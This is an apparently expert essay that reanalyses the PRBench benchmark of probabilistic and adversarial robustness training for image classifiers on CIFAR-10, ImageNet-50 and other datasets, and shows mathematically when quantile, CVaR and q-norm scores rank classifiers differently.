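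The Gaussian and Laplace tests mostly repeat the uniform test at two more sizes of noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard ResNet-18 scores 61.88% under Gaussian noise at 0.08 and 61.65% under uniform noise at 0.1. The two scores are 82.46% and 82.32% for a noise-trained network, and 96.68% and 96.59% for a PGD-trained one. Such close scores would be expected if the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation equal to the limit and the program clips larger values back to the limit. Its standard deviation after clipping is then 0.72 times the limit, compared with 0.58 for uniform noise, so it acts like uniform noise with a limit 24% higher. Laplace noise clipped in the same way has a standard deviation of 0.73 times the limit.

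### The training methods

Besides standard training, the benchmark includes six kinds of adversarial training. PGD training uses the loss on attacked images only. TRADES and MART add a penalty when the predicted probabilities for the clean and the attacked image differ, and MART also gives extra weight to images the network tends to get wrong. ALP and CLP penalize the squared distance between the outputs for the two images. Zhang and colleagues constructed the sixth, KL-PGD, to separate the effect of the attack from that of the loss. It searches for the perturbation that changes the prediction most, then trains the network to minimize ordinary cross-entropy on the perturbed image.

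A second group of methods trains on a statistic of the perturbation loss. Noise training minimizes the mean, with one random draw per image, and comes in uniform, Gaussian and Laplace versions. CVaR training uses 20 draws. Zhang and colleagues place EVaR training in the same category as CVaR, but their result tables have no separate row for it, so the benchmark can't confirm or refute the large advantage the EVaR paper reported.

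The remaining method, AT-PR, is a hybrid that some of the same researchers published in 2025. It trains on one adversarial example per image, but chooses the example differently from PGD:

1. Run PGD from several starting points to collect a set of adversarial examples (five in the benchmark).
2. From each one, follow the gradient to the nearest decision boundary and measure the distance.
3. Train on the example that lies farthest from its boundary.

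AT-PR chooses the example in the middle of the widest region where every perturbation fools the network. Removing this region is meant to cause the largest drop in the share of perturbations that fool the network. In thousands of dimensions, a region's width is only weakly linked to that share, because a fairly wide region can fill a negligible part of the neighborhood. With a flat boundary and two labels, the example farthest past the boundary also has the largest loss, so PGD would look for it anyway. It is therefore unsurprising that AT-PR behaves much like PGD training.

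### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives accuracies in percent for seven ResNet-18 networks. The clean and AutoAttack columns include all test images. The two noise columns give the basic score under uniform noise. Like the quantile column, they include only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Noise, 8/255 | Noise, 0.12 | Quantile, ρ = 0.01 | Seconds per epoch |
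|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85 | 0.00 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 89.82 | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.00 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 94.90 | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 0.00 | 98.67 | 68.27 | 92.56 | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 44.01 | 99.68 | 95.46 | 98.24 | 160 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 98.01 | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.34 | 48.99 | 99.55 | 94.55 | 98.22 | 25 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 44.77 | 99.63 | 94.72 | 98.14 | 27 |

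The main conclusion rests on the last three accuracy columns, where every adversarially trained network beats every noise-trained and CVaR-trained one, and the lead is large at 0.12. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 7 to 12 points in these rows, and by 21 for ALP. Noise training lowers it by less than a point but does not protect against AutoAttack.

AT-PR is 2.5 points more accurate than PGD training on clean images and 2.3 points less accurate under AutoAttack, and it takes five times as long to train. KL-PGD is slightly better than AT-PR on both clean and attacked images, slightly worse on noisy ones, and trains in a sixth of the time. Choosing a milder attack seems to help about as much as searching for the widest region of errors.

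### Which images count

Because the benchmark's two noise scores leave out misclassified images, a classifier with low clean accuracy can still score high on them. A classifier that outputs "cat" for every CIFAR-10 image has a clean accuracy of 10%, but both of its noise scores are 100% because it classifies the cats correctly under all noise. The network with the lowest clean accuracy in the CIFAR-10 comparison, trained with ALP, misclassifies more than a quarter of the clean images but has a quantile accuracy of 97.85% at $\rho=0.01$.

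The networks are also tested on different images, because each is tested only on the images it classifies correctly. This mostly excludes the hard images for a network with 84% accuracy, while a network with 95% accuracy is tested on many images close to a decision boundary.

Zhang and colleagues justify the exclusion by arguing that keeping a wrong answer under noise isn't meaningful robustness. But quantile accuracy compares each prediction with the true label, so an image that stays wrong already counts as a failure. They also quote *GREAT Score* (2024), which assigns misclassified inputs a robustness of zero. Scoring these inputs as zero would lower the average, whereas leaving them out usually raises it.

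Multiplying a score by clean accuracy counts the excluded images as failures. For quantile accuracy, the product equals the share of images that pass the repaired test of Bungert and colleagues, which also requires the right answer without noise. The table gives these products as percentages of all test images.

| Training | Quantile, ρ = 0.01 | Noise, 8/255 | Noise, 0.08 | Noise, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
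| Standard | 85.2 | 92.6 | 72.3 | 44.6 |
| Uniform noise | 89.4 | 93.3 | 85.6 | 66.4 |
| CVaR | 83.2 | 88.7 | 78.9 | 61.4 |
| AT-PR | 84.8 | 86.1 | 84.7 | 82.4 |
| PGD | 82.2 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 |
| TRADES | 81.9 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 78.8 |
| KL-PGD | 85.9 | 87.2 | 85.7 | 82.9 |

Noise training now has the highest quantile accuracy, and even standard training beats PGD training by three points. Noise training therefore suits a user who wants the most correct answers under noise of the size used in training. Adversarial training does better once the noise is much larger. KL-PGD matches uniform-noise training at a noise size of 0.08 and leads it by more than 16 points at 0.12.

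Training on larger noise moves that crossing point. The network trained on Gaussian noise, which is effectively larger, classifies 86.0% of all images correctly under uniform noise at 0.1, against 84.5% for KL-PGD and 81.0% for PGD training. At 0.12 it matches PGD training and is about three points behind KL-PGD. The comparison includes no network trained on noise as large as 0.12, although training on such noise would be the natural method for someone who expects it.

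The benchmark also combines seven equally weighted measures into one composite score: clean accuracy, performance under PGD, both noise scores, two generalization gaps and training time. Adversarial training has the best composite score, but two of the seven measures leave out misclassified images, so this ranking has the same problem.

### Larger images and other networks

ImageNet-50 consists of 50 classes from ImageNet, with images of 224 by 224 pixels. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on about 64,000 images and tested it on 2,500. The values in the last two columns of the table are again multiplied by clean accuracy.

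| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Quantile, ρ = 0.01, clean errors excluded | Quantile, ρ = 0.01, all images | Noise, 0.12, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.94 | 0.00 | 96.23 | 76.9 | 69.9 |
| Uniform noise | 79.49 | 0.00 | 96.66 | 76.8 | 70.3 |
| CVaR | 77.07 | 0.00 | 95.09 | 73.3 | 67.1 |
| PGD | 63.32 | 31.76 | 99.40 | 62.9 | 58.8 |
| KL-PGD | 69.86 | 27.40 | 98.83 | 69.0 | 64.9 |

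PGD training is ahead by about three points when clean errors are excluded. When all images are counted, it is 14 points behind standard training at $\rho=0.01$ and 11 points behind under the largest noise. Noise does much less harm here than on CIFAR-10. The standard network keeps 87% of its correct answers at $\rho=0.12$, compared with 47% on CIFAR-10, probably in part because random changes to 150,528 pixel values cancel out more fully than changes to 3,072. Adversarial training therefore has little noise damage to prevent, and it lowers clean accuracy by more.

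The same pattern holds for a large pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10. With standard training, 94.9% of all images pass the quantile test at $\rho=0.01$, compared with 86.5% with PGD training. Standard training is still one percentage point ahead on average accuracy at 0.12.

CINIC-10, which mixes CIFAR-10 with downscaled ImageNet images, is an exception. A standard ResNet-18 is very sensitive to noise on this dataset, and only 36.2% of all images pass at $\rho=0.01$, compared with 67.0% for PGD training. But uniform-noise training reaches 78.8%, so adversarial training is not the best remedy even here.

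The scores Zhang and colleagues report also include an exception in the other direction. On MNIST with Gaussian noise of at most 0.45, the PGD-trained network keeps 90.42% of its correct answers, while the network trained on Laplace noise keeps 99.52%. PGD training used a limit of 0.3, so its protection can fail when the limit is considerably higher.

### The conflict with the 2022 result

Robey and colleagues found in 2022 that CVaR training gave higher quantile accuracy than adversarial training, but PRBench found the opposite. Both comparisons use ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise of at most 8/255, so the noise and the perturbation limit can't explain the difference. The table below gives quantile accuracy at $\rho=0.01$, in percent.

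| Training | 2022, all images | PRBench, clean errors excluded | PRBench, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.17 | 89.82 | 85.2 |
| Uniform noise | 79.19 | 94.90 | 89.4 |
| CVaR | 88.55 | 92.56 | 83.2 |
| PGD | 82.32 | 98.01 | 82.2 |

Most of the conflict comes from the excluded images. Once they count as failures, PGD training scores almost the same in both studies. CVaR training is ahead of it in both, but by only one point in PRBench, compared with six in the other study.

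The remaining difference must come from the CVaR networks themselves. The one in PRBench has a clean accuracy of 89.91%, four points below that of Robey and colleagues' 2022 network. Under ten steps of PGD, it classifies 41.79% of images correctly, compared with 0.71% for the 2022 network. It is not robust, however, because the C&W attack and AutoAttack both reduce its accuracy to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss evidently gives PGD poor search directions on this network.

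The training tail share is a likely cause of the five-point gap. Robey and colleagues tuned it, while PRBench's list of CVaR settings includes the 20 draws but not the tail share. In experiments by Bungert and colleagues, changing this setting alone moved quantile accuracy by more than eleven points.

In 2022, noise training did no better than standard training, but in PRBench, noise training with a single draw per image reaches 89.4% on a slightly stricter test. This is slightly higher than the 88.55% the CVaR method reached in 2022, which strengthens the earlier suspicion that the CVaR method's success came from ordinary training on noise.

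### The generalization gap

Adversarial training also widens the generalization gap, the difference between scores on training images and on new ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gap in noise accuracy is 11.4 points for PGD training, 6.2 for standard training, 4.8 for uniform-noise training and 3.9 for CVaR training.

These gaps can't be based on the same definition as the noise scores. The PGD-trained network scores 99.63% on test images, and adding 11.4 points would put its training score above 100%. The gaps make sense if misclassified images count as failures, with a score of about 95% on training images and 83.5% on test images. In that case, much of the gap is ordinary overfitting on clean images.

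Zhang and colleagues analyze generalization through algorithmic stability, a measure of how much the result of training would change if one training example were replaced. Building on work by Xiao and colleagues from 2022, they bound the gap by

$$\frac1n+\frac{2G^2+nGJ}{B(n-1)}\,T,$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $T$ the number of weight updates. $G$ limits how fast the loss can change with the weights, $B$ limits how fast its gradient can change, and $J$ is an allowance for sudden jumps in the gradient. If $J$ is zero, more data shrinks the bound towards zero. Otherwise the bound never falls below about $GJT/B$, however many examples there are.

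Adversarial training has such jumps because a tiny change in the weights can move the worst perturbation to a different part of the neighborhood. In the theorem, $J$ grows with the size of the neighborhood. The theorem also assumes a learning rate proportional to $1/t$ after $t$ updates, but the benchmark keeps the rate fixed for the first 75 of 100 epochs. The theorem can suggest which methods should overfit more, but not by how much.

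For CVaR training, a proposition states that the jumps disappear. As printed, this is too strong. Take a network with one weight $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1, and let its loss be $1+\theta u$, where the perturbation $u$ is uniform between $-1$ and 1. For each fixed $u$, the gradient never changes. But the CVaR is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho = 1+(1-\rho)\,|\theta|,$$

which has a kink at $\theta=0$. The adversarial loss is $1+|\theta|$, so at $\rho=0.05$ the jump under CVaR is 95% as large. The average loss is 1 for every $\theta$ and has no kink, so the claim does hold for noise training.

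The practical point still holds in high dimension. If $u$ is the average of 3,072 independent pixel changes, CVaR at $\rho=0.05$ is so far below the maximum that its jump is only about 2% of the adversarial jump. This would still explain why CVaR training overfits less.

Another theorem covers TRADES, MART, ALP and CLP, which penalize differences between clean and attacked predictions. If training makes these differences small, the allowance $J$ can be lower than for PGD training. The gaps in accuracy under PGD are consistent with this. They are 25.0 points for PGD training, 17.4 for MART, 16.1 for TRADES, 15.3 for CLP and 8.4 for ALP. But KL-PGD has no penalty and its gap is only 14.6 points, so the choice of attack must matter too, which the theorem doesn't cover.

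Zhang and colleagues narrowed the generalization gap by combining TRADES with Chen and Lee's method for filtering the training data. The gap fell from 16.5 to between 10 and 11 points under PGD, and from 9.6 to between 4.6 and 6.1 points under noise. Clean accuracy hardly changed, and training took less time.

### Natural corruptions

All the noise in PRBench changes each pixel independently. Blur, fog, poor lighting and compression are more common in photographs, and they change many pixels together. The benchmark includes no images with these defects, so it doesn't show whether a network with high quantile accuracy classifies them more accurately.

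Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closer to this question in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, though with a different kind of score. They study six large networks from OpenAI and Meta that turn an image into a vector, called an embedding, which other programs use for tasks such as classification. For each image and each of nine kinds of change, they compute the embeddings of several altered versions. Their preferred score, which needs no labels, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all of these embeddings, so a robust network has a small radius.

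A classifier's average accuracy on altered versions of an image was roughly linear in this radius. Glass blur, for example, lowered the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier by 9.4%. So a score computed around single images can predict accuracy under realistic changes. However, Liu and colleagues computed the radius from the same kinds of change under which they wanted to predict accuracy. Predicting accuracy under fog from a score based on pixel noise would be a much harder test.

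The radius is also a worst-case score, since one distant embedding is enough to enlarge the ball. The worst case is easy to find here because each kind of change varies only one setting, such as compression strength. In the paper's test on compressed images, five evenly spaced settings were nearly enough for a stable estimate. A quantile version, with a ball that may leave out a share $\rho$ of the embeddings, would be simple to define, but it is less needed when one setting varies than when thousands of independent pixels do.

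Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, do use a quantile, but they take it after averaging the error over inputs. They add Gaussian noise to a whole test set, compute the mean squared error, repeat this many times, and report the level that the error stays below 95% of the time. This averaging removes most of the tail. On their 1,000 MNIST digits, with independent noise on each digit, the reported level would lie above the mean error by only about 5% of the typical variation in a single digit's error. A network with a few very fragile inputs could therefore score almost the same as one with none. They also trained one small network for each of five data sets, so their results don't rank training methods.

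## When two scores order classifiers differently

In the published experiments, some rankings reversed as $q$ rose or the tail share fell. Under the 0-1 loss, each score is the mean over inputs of a function of the failure share $p(x)$, as in the general form of Bungert and colleagues. The scores differ only in that function, which is why they can rank classifiers differently.

Suppose classifier A fails on 1% of the perturbations around every input, while classifier B fails on all perturbations around 5% of inputs and on none around the others. B misclassifies that 5% with or without noise. Every function in the table is 0 at $p=0$ and 1 at $p=1$, so B scores 0.05 under every function, and A's score is the function's value at $p=0.01$.

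| Score | Function of p | Score of A | B has the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $p$ | 0.01 | never |
| q-norm | $p^{1/q}$ | 0.10 at q = 2, 0.63 at q = 10 | for q above 1.54 |
| Tilted loss | $\frac1t\ln(1+p(e^t-1))$ | 0.18 at t = 5 | for t above 2.76 |
| CVaR | $\min(p/\rho,1)$ | 0.20 at ρ = 0.05 | for ρ below 0.2 |
| Quantile | 1 if $p>\rho$, otherwise 0 | 0 at ρ = 0.05 | for ρ below 0.01 |
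| Essential supremum | 1 if $p>0$, otherwise 0 | 1 | always |

Solving $0.01^{1/q}=0.05$ gives the threshold $q=\ln 100/\ln 20\approx1.54$. For any tail share $\rho$ between 0.01 and 0.2, the quantile score and CVaR order the classifiers differently. A's errors don't affect the quantile score in this range, but CVaR multiplies their average by $1/\rho$, which is between 5 and 100.

Which classifier is better depends on the use. If each input arrives once with random noise, A makes one error in 100 and B makes one in 20. But if someone can submit $k$ noisy copies of an input and needs only one error, their chance of success is $1-(1-p)^k$. For A, this is 4.9% with five copies and 5.9% with six, so B is safer from six copies on.

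### One curve determines every 0-1 score

Let $G(s)$ be the fraction of inputs with $p(x)>s$, which is one minus the quantile accuracy at tail share $s$. The other scores are weighted areas under this curve:

$$\text{average}=\int_0^1 G(s)\,ds,\qquad \text{CVaR}=\frac1\rho\int_0^\rho G(s)\,ds,\qquad \text{q-norm}=\frac1q\int_0^1 s^{1/q-1}G(s)\,ds .$$

A classifier whose quantile accuracy is at least as high as another's at every tail share therefore does at least as well on every score in the table. This relation is called first-order dominance. *Stochastic dominance of sums of risks under dependence conditions* (2025) states that one random quantity exceeds every level less often than another exactly when every increasing function of it has a lower mean.

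If the two curves cross once, as they do for A and B, the order by CVaR can change at most once as the tail share grows. The difference between the two areas grows up to the crossing and shrinks after it, so it can return to zero at most once, at a larger tail share than the crossing. The order by $q$-norm can also change at most once as $q$ grows, because a larger $q$ moves weight towards small $s$.

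This gives a prediction for two CIFAR-10 networks that Robey and colleagues tested, one with standard training and one trained with DALE. Their quantile accuracies, interpolated in $\log\rho$, cross near $\rho=0.04$. If the same trend continues below $\rho=0.01$, the networks' order under the CVaR of the 0-1 loss switches near $\rho=0.11$. At $\rho=0.05$, the standard network would then have higher quantile accuracy, but the DALE network would have lower CVaR. The DALE network would still have lower CVaR there if both accuracy curves were flat below $\rho=0.01$. The published CVaR results probably use cross-entropy instead of the 0-1 loss, so they do not test this prediction.

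### When CVaR settles the q-norm

A weaker condition is enough for the q-norm. Its function $p^{1/q}$ is concave, and one can build it from the functions for the average and for CVaR:

$$p^{1/q}=\frac1q\,p+\frac{q-1}{q^2}\int_0^1\rho^{1/q-1}\min(p/\rho,1)\,d\rho .$$

The weights on the right add up to 1, so under the 0-1 loss the q-norm is a weighted average of the plain mean and CVaR at all tail shares. A classifier with a lower mean CVaR at every tail share therefore has a lower q-norm at every $q$.

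In the same formula, tail shares below $r$ have total weight $(1-1/q)\,r^{1/q}$. Half of the weight therefore lies on tail shares below 0.003 at $q=10$, and below about $2\times10^{-30}$ at $q=100$.

The quantile score can disagree with all of these because it is a step function of each input's failure rate, and a step function is not concave. Suppose one classifier fails on 4% of perturbations around half of the inputs and never around the rest, while another fails on 2% around every input. Both have an average error of 2%. The first has the lower CVaR at every tail share below 0.04 and the same CVaR above it. But at $\rho=0.03$, half of the first classifier's inputs fail the quantile test and none of the second's do.

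### Losses of any size

With cross-entropy, one number per input no longer describes the perturbation loss, so we have to compare its whole distribution. Under the strongest condition, around every input and for every level $t$, classifier A's loss exceeds $t$ on no larger a share of perturbations than classifier B's. *On Joint Marginal Expected Shortfall and Associated Contribution Risk Measures* (Pu, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) states that this is equivalent to A's loss quantile being no higher than B's at every tail share.

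All the scores then agree. CVaR is an average of quantiles, the essential supremum is the quantile at $\rho=0$, and for the q-norm

$$\mathbb E[L^q]=\int_0^\infty q\,t^{q-1}\,\mathbb P(L>t)\,dt .$$

Taking the mean over inputs preserves the order. The true maximum agrees too whenever it equals the essential supremum.

Comparing losses pooled over all inputs doesn't determine which classifier has the lower q-norm, because the score takes the root separately for each input. For example, A fails on 1% of the pooled perturbations and B on 5%, so A's pooled 0-1 loss is lower at every level, but B has the lower q-norm at $q=2$.

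Now suppose we know only that one classifier's CVaR is no higher than the other's around every input and at every tail share. *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One* (Guéant, 2026) calls this the increasing convex order and lists two equivalent conditions. One is that $\mathbb E[\phi(L)]$ is no higher for any nondecreasing convex function $\phi$. The other is that the mean excess $\mathbb E[(L-t)_+]$ is no higher for any $t$. Actuaries call this order the stop-loss order because the mean excess is the fair premium for insurance against losses above $t$.

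The step from CVaR to the q-norm takes two formulas:

$$\mathbb E[(L-t)_+]=\max_{0\le\rho\le1}\rho\,\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(L)-t\big),\qquad L^q=q(q-1)\int_0^\infty t^{q-2}(L-t)_+\,dt\quad(q>1).$$

In the first formula, $\rho(\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho-t)$ is the integral of the quantile minus $t$ over tail shares up to $\rho$. It is largest at the $\rho$ where the quantile falls to $t$, and there it equals the mean excess. A classifier with lower CVaR at every $\rho$ therefore has a lower mean excess at every $t$. By the second formula, its average of $L^q$ is also lower, and so is the $q$-th root. At $q=1$ the score is CVaR at $\rho=1$, so it is lower too.

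The tilted loss also agrees, because $e^{tL}$ is a nondecreasing convex function of the loss for $t>0$. EVaR agrees too, because it adds a constant to the tilted loss at each $t$ and takes the minimum over $t$. *Comonotonic improvement under feasibility constraints* (2026) lists many other risk measures that give a lower score to the less spread-out of two losses with the same mean.

The quantile is an exception, as *Ordering and Inequalities for Mixtures on Risk Aggregation* (2020) points out. For example, one classifier might have a loss of 1 on each of ten equally likely perturbations, while a second has a loss of 0 on nine and 10 on the last. Both have a mean loss of 1. The first classifier's CVaR is 1 at every tail share $\rho$, while the second's rises from 1 to 10 as $\rho$ falls. At $q=2$ their q-norm scores are 1 and 3.16. But at $\rho=0.2$ their quantile scores are 1 and 0, so the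 second classifier ranks higher. Its loss has the same distribution as the first one's loss plus mean-zero noise, and the quantile at this $\rho$ ignores the noise's one large positive value.

CVaR can order two classifiers differently from every q-norm with $q\ge1$. Suppose there are 22 equally likely perturbations. The first classifier has a loss of 3 on 21 of them and 0 on the other, and the second has a loss of 4 on 10 of them and 2 on the other 12. The first has the lower q-norm for every $q\ge1$, but at $\rho=21/22$ its CVaR is 3, compared with 2.95 for the second.

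For general losses, the condition on CVaR must hold around each input, and a lower mean over inputs is not enough. For example, a test set might have two inputs with ten perturbations each. Classifier A has a loss of 1 on every perturbation of the first input, and losses of 0 on nine perturbations and 10 on the tenth for the second input. Classifier B has losses of 0.5 on nine perturbations and 5.5 on the tenth for both inputs. Their mean CVaRs are equal at every tail share, but at $q=2$ the mean q-norm is 2.08 for A and 1.80 for B. If we cut all of A's losses by 1%, A has a lower mean CVaR than B at every tail share but still has a higher mean q-norm, 2.06. A plot of mean CVaR against $\rho$ therefore cannot determine the q-norm ranking under cross-entropy, although it can under the 0-1 loss.

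Two separately trained networks rarely satisfy a condition that must hold for every input, because each usually gets some images right that the other gets wrong. It is therefore normal for scores to disagree, and comparisons should allow for this.

### Sensitivity to the scale of the loss

Multiplying every loss by the same constant does not change how the q-norm, the quantile or CVaR ranks classifiers, but it can change how the tilted loss ranks them.

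Adding a constant to every loss raises the quantile and CVaR by that constant, so it leaves their rankings unchanged, but it can reverse a q-norm ranking. Suppose one classifier has a loss of 2 on all ten perturbations and another has a loss of 0 on nine and 10 on the last. At $q=2$ the first has the lower score, 2 against 3.16. If we add 5 to every loss, the second has the lower score, 6.71 against 7, because a high baseline loss makes the q-norm less sensitive to the tail.

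For perturbations of a single input, the quantile ranks classifiers the same way under any increasing transformation of the loss, so cross-entropy and the probability given to the wrong labels produce the same ranking. Such a transformation can change the ranking by CVaR or the q-norm, and also the ranking by the quantile score averaged over inputs.

### What the parameter means

Under the 0-1 loss, CVaR with tail share $\rho=1/k$ approximates the chance that at least one of $k$ random perturbations causes an error. It is never below that chance and never more than 1.58 times it. CVaR at $\rho=0.01$ is therefore a pessimistic estimate of the chance that someone with 100 random tries causes an error.

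How far into the tail a given $q$ reaches depends on the loss. Under the 0-1 loss, $q=100$ gives half of its weight to extremely small tail shares. For the smooth loss $e^{w\cdot\delta}$ from the worked case in 3,072 dimensions, the same $q$ reaches less far into the tail than the quantile at $\rho=0.01$. The table gives the logarithm of each score on that smooth loss as a percentage of the logarithm of the maximum, which shows how much of the worst possible shift each score reflects.

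| Score | Share of the worst-case shift |
|---|---|
| q-norm, q = 100 | 1.7% |
| q-norm, q = 1,000 | 16% |
| Quantile, ρ = 0.01 | 2.4% |
| CVaR, ρ = 0.01 | 2.8% |
| Quantile, ρ = 10⁻⁹ | 6% |
| Quantile, ρ = 10⁻¹⁰⁹ | 23% |

Reaching half of the worst-case shift takes a $q$ of about 4,300 for the q-norm and a tail share of about $10^{-545}$ for the quantile. Either score can in theory come arbitrarily close to the worst case, but the q-norm gets closer in practice because its estimator follows the gradient. Estimating the quantile would require a method such as splitting, which could measure shares only down to about $10^{-109}$ in the experiments of Webb and colleagues.

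### What each score costs to sample

For B, one random draw per input gives every 0-1 score exactly, because its failures do not depend on the perturbation. A's scores are much harder to estimate. With 100 draws per input, its estimated q-norm at $q=10$ averages 0.41 instead of 0.63, and its estimated CVaR at $\rho=0.01$ averages 0.63 instead of 1. Both underestimates favor A, but B still ranks first. The same draws overestimate A's quantile score at $\rho=0.01$. Its true value is 0, but A misclassifies two or more of the 100 draws for 26% of inputs, so its estimated score is 0.26 and B wrongly ranks first.

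General error bounds for CVaR require many draws when the tail share $\rho$ is small. For losses with a finite second moment, *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) bounds the chance of an error above $\varepsilon$ by $8\exp(-c\,n\rho^2\varepsilon^2)$, where $n$ is the number of draws and $c$ depends on the loss distribution. *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails* (2020) gives a bound that depends on $n$, $\rho$ and $\varepsilon$ in the same way. If the constants stay fixed, halving $\rho$ quadruples the number of draws needed for the same guarantee.

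Estimating CVaR takes fewer draws with the 0-1 loss. The standard deviation of the estimate is at most about $1/\sqrt{n\rho}$, so halving $\rho$ only doubles the number of draws needed for the same accuracy. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 for one input at $\rho=0.01$ takes about 10,000 draws.

### A curve or a single number

Researchers who study attacks have had a similar debate about the size of the neighborhood. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed replacing accuracy at one perturbation size with a curve over all sizes. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) showed that the choice of perturbation size and distance measure can heavily bias a ranking, and recommended curves as the standard tool. According to *Adversarial Frontiers*, standard evaluations still report accuracy at one fixed size.

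The case for a curve over $\rho$ is at least as strong as the case for one over perturbation size. A single value can hide a reversal, as it does for A and B, and under the 0-1 loss the quantile curve determines all the other scores. The quantile curve also takes little computation, because it needs only the number of errors among the random draws for each image, and the same draws can be used for every tail share. Curves over perturbation size require a strong attack on every image, which the 2020 paper names as their main limitation.

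One path-sampling run can also produce a curve over $q$. The estimate at $q=1000$ averages log losses from $t=0$ to $t=1000$, and stopping the average at $t=100$ gives an estimate for $q=100$. But only five of 50 evenly spaced samples have $t$ below 100, so the run would need more samples near zero.

If two quantile curves do not cross, all the 0-1 scores rank the classifiers in the same order, so one number is enough. Crossing curves do not determine which classifier is better, but someone who must choose a network or tune a training setting automatically still needs one number. A curve also lets an author pick the most flattering point afterwards, and in the example either A or B can win that way. Fixing the parameter in advance, based on how the classifier will be used, prevents this. For instance, if an intruder could submit about 100 noisy copies before anyone noticed, CVaR at $\rho=0.01$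 would be a sensible choice.

Even a full curve from random draws ends far from the worst case. For the CIFAR-10 network that Robey and colleagues trained with their own method, quantile accuracy at a tail share of 1% is about 88 points higher than accuracy under PGD. The drop must occur at smaller tail shares, but 100 draws per image are too few to locate it.
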